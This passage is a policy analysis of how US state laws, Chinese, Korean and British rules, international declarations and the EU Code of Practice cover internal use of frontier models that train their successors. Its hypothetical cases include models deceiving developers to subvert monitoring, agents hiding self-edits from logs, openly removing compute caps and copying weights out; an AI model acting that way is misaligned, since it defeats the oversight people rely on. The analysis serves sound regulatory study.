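Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records laws. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's statute gives a similar power for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not explicitly for the internal-use summaries, which it restricts to staff with a specific need to know. California's emergency office may therefore be unsure whether it can show a worrying summary to anyone with the expertise to judge it.

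### How the statutes define loss of control

The two laws share their definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

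- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- engage in "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The words "development" and "use" extend the definition to models that never leave the company. The definition also seems to cover risks that one model creates through another, because it refers to the use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model" without requiring them to be the same. If the older model in Case C builds a successor that later escapes control, the use of the older model has arguably contributed to the harm. On this reading, an assessment of internal use has to cover what the model might build as well as what it might do itself.

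The single-incident requirement limits what the statutes cover. If the model in Case C does research so fast that the staff can no longer check it properly, this could plausibly lead to disaster, but it isn't a catastrophic risk under the statutes until someone can foresee a particular kind of incident resulting from it.

The term "critical safety incident", which determines what must be reported to the state, is narrower in most respects. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is deception, where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur outside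 a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

This leaves out cases like Zelikman and colleagues' seed-improver experiment, in which programs openly dropped the limits on their own calls. If the model in Case C removed a cap on its computing budget as openly, and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report. If the model concealed the edit from the company's monitoring software, the developer might have to report it, but only after deciding that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator that wanted early warning of a self-improving system removing its own limits would want reports of both edits.

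### Deadlines, registration, whistleblowers and penalties

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
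| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the Act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's reporting deadline is stricter both because it is three days rather than fifteen and because the period starts once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The company therefore can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation.

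Only New York makes developers identify themselves. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people. It doesn't list the company's models, so the office will know which companies to ask but not which models they are running. The company must also pay a share of the state's costs for running the scheme. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is not much for a company of this size.

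The main advantage of California's law over New York's is its whistleblower rules. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains the training cluster may be the first to notice that a model has started an unexpected run, but could fall outside this group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

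SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law. They apply to risks from any "foundation model" a frontier developer builds, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Suppose the successor in Case C is a small model that gets its ability from the older model's better training methods. The framework need not cover it, because it isn't a frontier model, but the law still protects a covered employee who reports that it is dangerous.

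Only large developers face the civil penalties in the table. A company that has trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million must still report critical safety incidents, but neither statute's civil penalty clause applies if it fails to. It also has no duty to publish a framework or send internal-use summaries. These exemptions cover an important version of Case C, in which a well-funded startup sells nothing and uses each model only to build a better one. Such a company could run the most self-contained improvement loop in the industry with hardly any revenue. The revenue test spares small businesses, but it works badly for companies that choose not to sell anything.

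### Case C on the day training starts

Suppose the developer in Case C is large, has its headquarters in California and employs researchers in New York who use the older model. Both models will exceed 10^26 operations. The company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, and the older model starts training the successor on 1 April 2027.

On that day the developer must already have a published framework covering internal use of the older model, and must be following it. In New York it also needs a current disclosure statement, because the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. It still has duties on incidents and whistleblowers, and it still may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the new work takes the older model from limited to "extensive" internal use, the developer should carry out the review described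 in its framework before deciding on that use.

Neither law requires the company to notify anyone that the run has begun, seek permission, bring in an outside tester or publish anything. The company has just sent its summary for January to March. The next is due on 30 June, and if the run takes 80 days it will finish on 20 June. The successor could therefore be finished and working on a third model before either state receives any document that mentions it. The June summary must describe risk assessments but need not announce training runs.

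It isn't entirely clear whether the successor itself falls under the framework on 1 April. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" enough computing power. But a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and on the first morning the successor has used almost none. The sensible reading is that the two definitions together cover a model in training, since otherwise "initiated the training of, a frontier model" would mean very little. The developer in this example has duties for the older model either way, so the doubt affects only how much of the new run its framework has to cover.

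### What "extensively" decides

Kwon and Casper treat the undefined word "extensively" as the most important ambiguity in the two statutes. They point out that it could refer to the length or volume of use, how closely the company has integrated the model with its other systems, or how much the company relies on the results.

These measures can produce opposite results for automated research. Suppose that only 20 of the developer's 4,000 employees work with the older model, but that it directs 60% of the company's research computing. Its use would be slight by headcount but extensive by computing power. A framework that defined extensive use as "available to most staff" would let Case C go ahead without the review, but would require one for a coding assistant that the whole company used to fix bugs.

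The statutes' purpose favours measures that track danger, such as whether the model can start training runs, change code that monitors it or act for long periods without approval. But nothing in the text forbids a developer from using headcount instead.

The word "extensively" matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. It appears once in each statute, in the item on reviews before a decision. The duties to assess and manage the risk of internal use, and to summarise those assessments for the state, apply to any amount of internal use. A developer that defined "extensively" very narrowly would avoid a review at the start but would still have to address the same risks in its framework. It could, however, start using the model and assess the risk later, and that order matters a good deal when a system can alter its own successor.

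New York is better placed than California to close this gap. Its office can adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could define extensive use without new legislation. In early December 2026 there was no sign that it had. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. The state's yearly review of definitions covers who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model, but not the meaning of "deploy" or "extensively".

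### Which changes the developer must disclose

Kwon and Casper show the danger of letting developers set their own test for when a changed model needs a new transparency report. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools and workflows throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but no single change met the company's test, so none led to a disclosure.

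Requirements are even weaker for purely internal models. A developer must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so no report is due while the model stays inside the company, even under a strict definition of "substantially modified". The state learns of the daily changes in the example only if the company chooses to reassess the risk and then summarises the result.

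If the same developer sells the successor, it has to publish the successor's risk assessments and describe any outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require it to disclose how much of the design and training another model did. A reader of the report could learn whether the successor helps with weapons without finding out that its developers had stopped choosing the experiments.

Developers can also change their own frameworks. They must review them at least once a year, and if they make a "material modification" they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 doesn't define this term either. Having to justify a change publicly may deter some companies, but a company could still narrow its definition of extensive use, start the work the next day and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change.

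Illinois has gone further on checking whether companies follow their frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, evaluate whether the company substantially complies with the Act, and examine its internal controls. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

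An auditor of this kind could usefully ask why a model that directs most of the research computing isn't in "extensive" use. But a compliance audit compares a company with its own framework, so it can more easily show that the company broke its commitments than that the commitments were weak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says Illinois has stronger whistleblower rules than California, citing the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 already contains all of these, so the audits are the more important difference.

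### Why Cases B and D may fall outside

The vendor in Case B runs its coding agent on another company's model, so it is not a frontier developer and has none of these duties. If the underlying model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company that trained it does have duties, including publishing a transparency report before giving the vendor access. But the agent's changes to its own code do not produce a "substantially modified version" of the model, so they never require that company to update the report.

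The incident reporting rules also fit the agent badly. The model's developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its models, which should include an agent that escapes its user's control and injures somebody, if the developer finds out. But the provision on deception applies only when the model deceives the frontier developer. If the agent hides its edits from the vendor's logging system, or lies to a customer about what it has installed, it has deceived the people supervising it but not the company that trained the model. Nobody has to report that unless the consequences are serious enough to meet another part of the definition, though the vendor may report it voluntarily through the state's public reporting channel.

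The small firm in Case D fine-tunes a downloaded model, but its own training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it is probably not a frontier developer either. Its employees don't get SB 53's whistleblower protection, which applies only at frontier developers. California "encourages" frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. That provision doesn't cover this firm, although it too could use the public channel.

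The original developer might still have to consider such firms if it released the weights of a frontier model, because its published assessment should address foreseeable misuse and loss of control, including by people who modify the model. After that, it has no way of knowing what the firm's agent has done, and no duty to find out. The diagnostic software in Case A is outside these laws because a model that only reads scans isn't general enough to be a foundation model.

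### Filings and enforcement so far

The public can't tell how well the internal-use summaries are working. They are exempt from disclosure, and California's statute doesn't require the state to publish even the number it receives. California's first annual report of anonymized, aggregated information on critical safety incidents is not due until 2027, when the attorney general must also begin a similar yearly report on whistleblowers' disclosures. New York's office may include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety in its annual reports, which could cover general findings about internal use.

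No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The closest case is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 15 November. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The announcement's summary mentions cybersecurity incidents and "unsafe experiments" but not SB 53. Misleading the public is also a common claim under ordinary consumer law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

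The case is relevant because it targets development and testing. These are still only allegations, but if a court accepts that a company can be liable to the public for how it runs models before release, that would affect Case C more than a $1 million penalty would.

Three days earlier, advocacy groups had sued several large AI companies to stop new models (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). Private groups can't collect penalties under either state law. In California only the attorney general can sue for them, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. A group that learned that a company had breached its framework would have to persuade the attorney general to act or find another legal basis for a lawsuit.

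### Federal efforts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the conflict between the order and the act. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to preempt it by passing a law that overrides it.

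Congress has come closer to doing so in 2026 but has not done it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft covers topics from AI literacy to cybersecurity, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) considered its rules on frontier models the most important part for many developers.

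In July the sponsors turned that part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's announcement, published by Capitol Releases, it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set a uniform national standard on transparency, auditing and reporting for catastrophic risk. In a statement also carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" compared with the June draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July.

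Narrower preemption could still remove the rules that matter for Case C. The state duties on internal use almost all concern transparency and reporting about catastrophic risk, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make rules in that area uniform. The bill's stated purpose is federal oversight of "the development and deployment" of frontier models, so it could replace the state duties with federal ones that also apply before release. Developers would then face outside audits nationwide, which neither California nor New York requires. Whether replacing the state duties would improve oversight of self-improvement depends on whether the final text keeps something like the quarterly summaries.

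The state laws defer to the federal government in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's statute does not, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports directly.

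No federal statute in force addresses self-improving AI or the use of AI models to build other models. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is only a bill, and companies' commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026 are voluntary. The closest federal provision is section 515C, the rule on predetermined change control plans for medical devices. Federal law therefore provides a rule for the hospital software in Case A, but for the model training its successor in Case C, the binding American rules on internal use are state laws.

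## China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and international declarations

Few governments besides California and New York have laws that cover internal use. China's binding rules apply once a company offers a service to the public. South Korea's depend on training compute and on whether the company supplies AI to anyone, and the United Kingdom has no statute for the largest models. Several international declarations come closer to covering the model in Case C, which builds its successor inside a large developer, but nobody can enforce them.

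### China's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The same article excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public.

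This trigger suits the Measures' main purpose of controlling what the public reads and sees. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. A model that only writes training code doesn't serve the public, so a Chinese developer could run Case C for several generations outside the Measures, until the public could use a successor. Article 7 would then cover the successor's earlier training, but only by requiring lawful and suitable data. The Measures don't distinguish between training runs designed by people and those designed by another model.

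The small firm in Case D, which runs a self-improving agent on a downloaded model, is also outside the Measures if it uses the agent only for its own work.

One set of Chinese rules does apply to research. Since December 2023, companies and institutions have had to put certain projects through an ethics review, and the most sensitive ones through a second review by outside experts. The most sensitive projects include highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health. A regulator could argue that this category covers Case C, but it was plainly written with the place of use in mind, and a research agent inside a data centre fits it loosely.

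### Chinese guidance and the *Qiushi* essay

China's official guidance goes much further than its binding rules. The national cybersecurity standards committee has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the first version addressed autonomous behaviour that could rival human control, and version 2.0, from September 2025, developed this into principles for preventing AI from escaping human control.

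The preface to National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, describes a self-accelerating trend in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework also has a chapter of safety guidelines for developing models and algorithms, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) reports that companies should build safety into every step from design and development to retirement. The guidance therefore covers the development stage, which the Interim Measures leave out.

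It is not law. In a state television interview carried by Hangzhou.com.cn's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a guiding document, but also a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies. That may give it more force in practice than voluntary codes have elsewhere, because a developer that wants to launch a new public service has to deal with the regulator that oversaw the drafting.

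China still had no general AI law in early December 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, had listed a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but replaced it in the 2025 plan with a looser promise to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. ChinaTechNews reports that the government is turning its principles into concrete rules for AI agents, and that these rules are meant to leave decisions with the user. Such rules would help with the coding agent in Case B, which rewrites its own scaffolding, but would do little for Case C, where the only user is the developer.

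The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance in mid-November and a shorter version on 27 November. The shorter version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessments struggle to predict the limits of their abilities. It adds that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

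The essay's implications for policy are uncertain. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers take it as the journal's own view, some translate the key term as the milder "intelligence burst", and the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese developers are not slowing down either. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

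### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The safety duties in Article 32 apply to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by decree, currently 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California. The decree also sets conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. When the Act took effect, officials said that no Korean model met the test.

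A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life cycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

These duties apply only to an "AI business operator", which either develops AI and provides it to others or offers products and services that use AI from such a developer. A laboratory that uses its models internally and provides nothing to anyone else is therefore outside the Act, however large those models are.

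The harder case is a developer that already sells a chatbot but keeps a stronger model to itself. The chatbot makes the company an operator, and Article 32 then covers "AI systems" above the threshold without limiting these to systems the company has provided. Because a life cycle normally includes training, a literal reading would cover the private model even while it is being trained. A company could argue that the legislature wanted to regulate only the supply of AI, since it defined operators by it. The literal reading seems slightly better, but no court appears to have considered the question.

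The Act covers less of what foreign developers do. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and an internal training run in California has no obvious effect on either until the resulting product goes on sale in Korea.

Even where the duties apply, the penalties are light. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a small fraction of California's maximum. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

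### The United Kingdom

No British statute sets duties specifically for developers of frontier models. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for the companies building the most powerful models, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign that it had become law. General laws on data protection, equality, product safety and medical devices apply to AI that falls within their scope.

This covers Case A, the diagnostic software that retrains itself in hospitals, because the software is a medical device. In 2023 the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding principles for predetermined change control plans. Data protection law applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whether or not the system has been released. It would therefore cover the training of the successor in Case C if the training data included information about identifiable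 people. It protects those people's privacy but offers little protection against a model that nobody can control.

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and researches how to control them. It has no statutory powers, so it can't demand a model, inspect a training run without permission or delay a launch. Companies give it access by agreement, often before a release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024 when the institute and its American counterpart tested o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute can publish its findings, advise ministers and tell a company about a weakness in time to fix it.

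Unlike a law that applies only once a model is released, an agreement can cover whatever the two sides choose, including a model that will never leave the company. But the developer decides whether to offer the model, and a developer with something alarming to hide has the most reason to refuse.

British diplomacy has produced further pledges from AI developers. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding in any way.

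### Case C in three countries

Suppose the developer in Case C runs the whole project in Beijing, Seoul or London. It already sells an older chatbot to the public in each country, and both the research model and its successor exceed 10^26 operations.

| Country | Trigger | Research model, used only by staff | Successor, once the public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A generative AI service for the public | Outside the Interim Measures; guidance applies | Covered, with a security assessment and filing if it could sway public opinion |
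| South Korea | Training compute, for a company that provides AI | Arguably covered, because the company sells the chatbot | Covered if it meets the decree's other conditions |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | General law only; testing if the company agrees | General law only; testing if the company agrees |

If the developer stopped selling the chatbot, the argument that the Korean Act covers the research model would fail. The Act therefore has the same weakness as the American revenue tests, which exempt laboratories that sell nothing.

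### The Beijing red line and the Seoul commitments

The clearest international statement on self-improvement came from scientists at the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The participants, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines for AI. One would bar any AI system from copying or improving itself unless people had explicitly approved the step and helped with it. The scientists said this included creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

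Unlike the triggers in the statutes, this one depends on human approval, regardless of whether the model is on sale, how much compute it used or which part of itself it changed.

The scientists' red line does not specify what someone has to approve. The researchers who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine approved the experiment, but no one approved each of the 80 rounds in which agents rewrote their own code. If one approval at the start is enough, a developer could satisfy the red line in Case C and then let the model continue without further approval. If every change needs approval, the red line prohibits much ordinary research, and arguably the monthly retraining in Case A as well. The scientists also urged governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, but they were speaking for themselves, and no state took on an obligation.

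Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, which now wants a self-training model. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. The companies also agreed to assess risk before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds.

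The commitments reached further than most laws of the time because they used the word "develop". But they did not mention self-improvement, each company chose its own thresholds, and several companies missed the deadline without penalty. Their main legacy is the frontier safety frameworks that California and New York now require large developers to publish and follow.

### The heads of state's call

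*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September 2026 with the names of the president of the European Commission and of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The list did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

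The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

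The call never mentions self-improvement, and its testing demand, like the American transparency reports, would miss the model in Case C because that model is never deployed. The proposed institution would fit Case C better, since a model can cross a capability threshold inside a company and verification might let outsiders find out. For now the institution is only an idea to explore, and "mandatory" has no legal effect until a government passes a law.

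Others wanted the leaders to go further. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect and two other civil society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) made the same demand in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, citing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk.

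### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, is the only one of these texts that mentions internal use. In the version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This applies directly to Case C, where the developer would need a way to stop both the older model and the run producing its successor.

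Signatories also recognise the need for real-time monitoring of emerging capabilities and for reporting lines that protect internal researchers. Another passage covers sharing information on serious "AI control incidents" and other early signals of serious harm. California's incident rules don't cover a model that openly removes its own spending cap, but this could well count as an early signal under the Paris Call. However, signatories only recognise "the value" of strengthening such reporting, and the text doesn't require any particular report.

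For Case D, the developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The shutdown commitment does not help here, because developers no longer control a model once someone has downloaded it.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories and says the text remains open to endorsement. The Dutch list, from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

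That complaint is fair. The Call sets no common limit on risk, gives no date for the shutdown mechanisms and appoints nobody to check that they work. A signature might still matter indirectly, because a developer that signed the Paris Call without building a shutdown mechanism could face a claim of misleading the public, as OpenAI now does in California.

The United States and China may also reach a separate bilateral agreement. According to jacquesthibs, President Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting gives little more detail, and neither government has published a text.

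## Thresholds for automated AI research in the EU code and company frameworks

In a 2026 article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, two computer scientists at the University of Galway called for countries to work together to curtail some kinds of AI research. They correctly noted that the AI Act does not explicitly mention recursive self-improvement, but wrongly claimed that it "is strictly concerned with risks where humans misuse AI". The European Commission's copy of *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside deliberate misuse. It also lists risks from models copying themselves "or training other models", which describes Case C, the unreleased model that builds its successor, fairly well.

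A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one helps establish which systemic risks providers must assess and reduce under Article 55 of the Act. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-improvement in two places in its safety and security chapter. An appendix lists abilities that may be a source of systemic risk, including the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" and the ability to automate AI research and development. Companies use this list to identify their model's risks. The chapter also names four risks that every signatory must always assess. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter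 lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a possible cause.

Under the Code, a signatory whose model automates research must assess whether it could lose control of that model. It must treat the speed of the research as a risk in itself only if its own analysis identifies it as one. A company could therefore keep firm control of its models while improving them faster than any regulator could follow, and the Code largely lets that company decide whether this is a problem.

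### What the Code requires in Case C

If the developer in Case C has signed the Code and accepts the disputed view that the AI Act covers its internal model, it must assess the model throughout its life, with light tests at trigger points that it sets in advance, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or access to new tools. It must define measurable tiers of risk for loss of control, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. On paper, this goes further than California's law, which does not require a developer to stop.

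The developer must also send the AI Office a Model Report, but only by the time it places a model on the market. If the research model stays inside the company and internal use does not count as placing on the market, no report on it is due. The AI Office might still learn about the research model from a report on another model. Each report must describe how its model has been used, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

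If the developer released a chatbot in January and planned to let its research model train a successor in April, the January report should have mentioned that plan. But the outlook need only be "high-level", and the Code tells the AI Office to treat statements about future plans as subject to change. A company that decided in February to hand the research over to its model would therefore not have made a false statement in January. Neither California nor New York requires notice of such plans.

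Companies must update a report when something materially undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. This requirement covers gains from scaffolding, which add nothing to the compute totals in the AI Act or the American state laws. If a company deliberately changes a model that is on sale, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For a change that stays internal, the company only has to finish the assessment within a "reasonable" time.

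The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's copying of its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

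If the model in Case C copied itself to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to report it under the Code, but might not have to report it under California's law. If a model instead openly removed the cap on its own computing budget, that would be a "near miss" at most. A near miss is a reason to update the Model Report, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting it separately.

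### Who signed, and what a signature changes

The European Commission (2025) list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. The experts who led the drafting expected the safety and security chapter to apply to only five to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

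Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission describes the Code as a tool for showing compliance with the Act. A company that signs gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, but following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that it has obeyed the law. A company that refuses has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. Meta therefore can't escape Recital 110 by refusing to sign, but it does avoid some specific promises that aren't in the Act, such as the six-month outlook.

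During the first year, the AI Office worked with signatories informally and treated incomplete compliance as a good-faith effort. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents and order a company to reduce a risk. It enforces the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that left the use of AI in research out of its report would not automatically have broken the law. But the omission would have weakened its proof of compliance and given the AI Office a good reason to ask questions.

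### Three companies' thresholds

Under the Code, each company defines its own tiers. Long before the Code existed, the leading developers had begun publishing frontier safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to assess a model or add safeguards. The three with the clearest thresholds for AI research are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

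| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None since February 2026 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through the use of AI |
| Upper threshold | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Models could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
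| What the upper one triggers | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Outside review of the risk report if it is heavily redacted; tighter security and monitoring | Tighter security and a reviewed argument that the model is safe |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is large-scale |
| Position in 2026 | The announced Critical rating is for cybersecurity | Not reached in August, by the company's account; very close in October, by METR's | Not reached in October, by the company's account |

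All three measure how AI affects the pace of research, which neither the AI Act nor the state laws try to do, but their thresholds differ. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed puts the company at the edge of its own upper threshold, while OpenAI's speed test requires a fivefold acceleration.

### OpenAI: a halt that OpenAI can end

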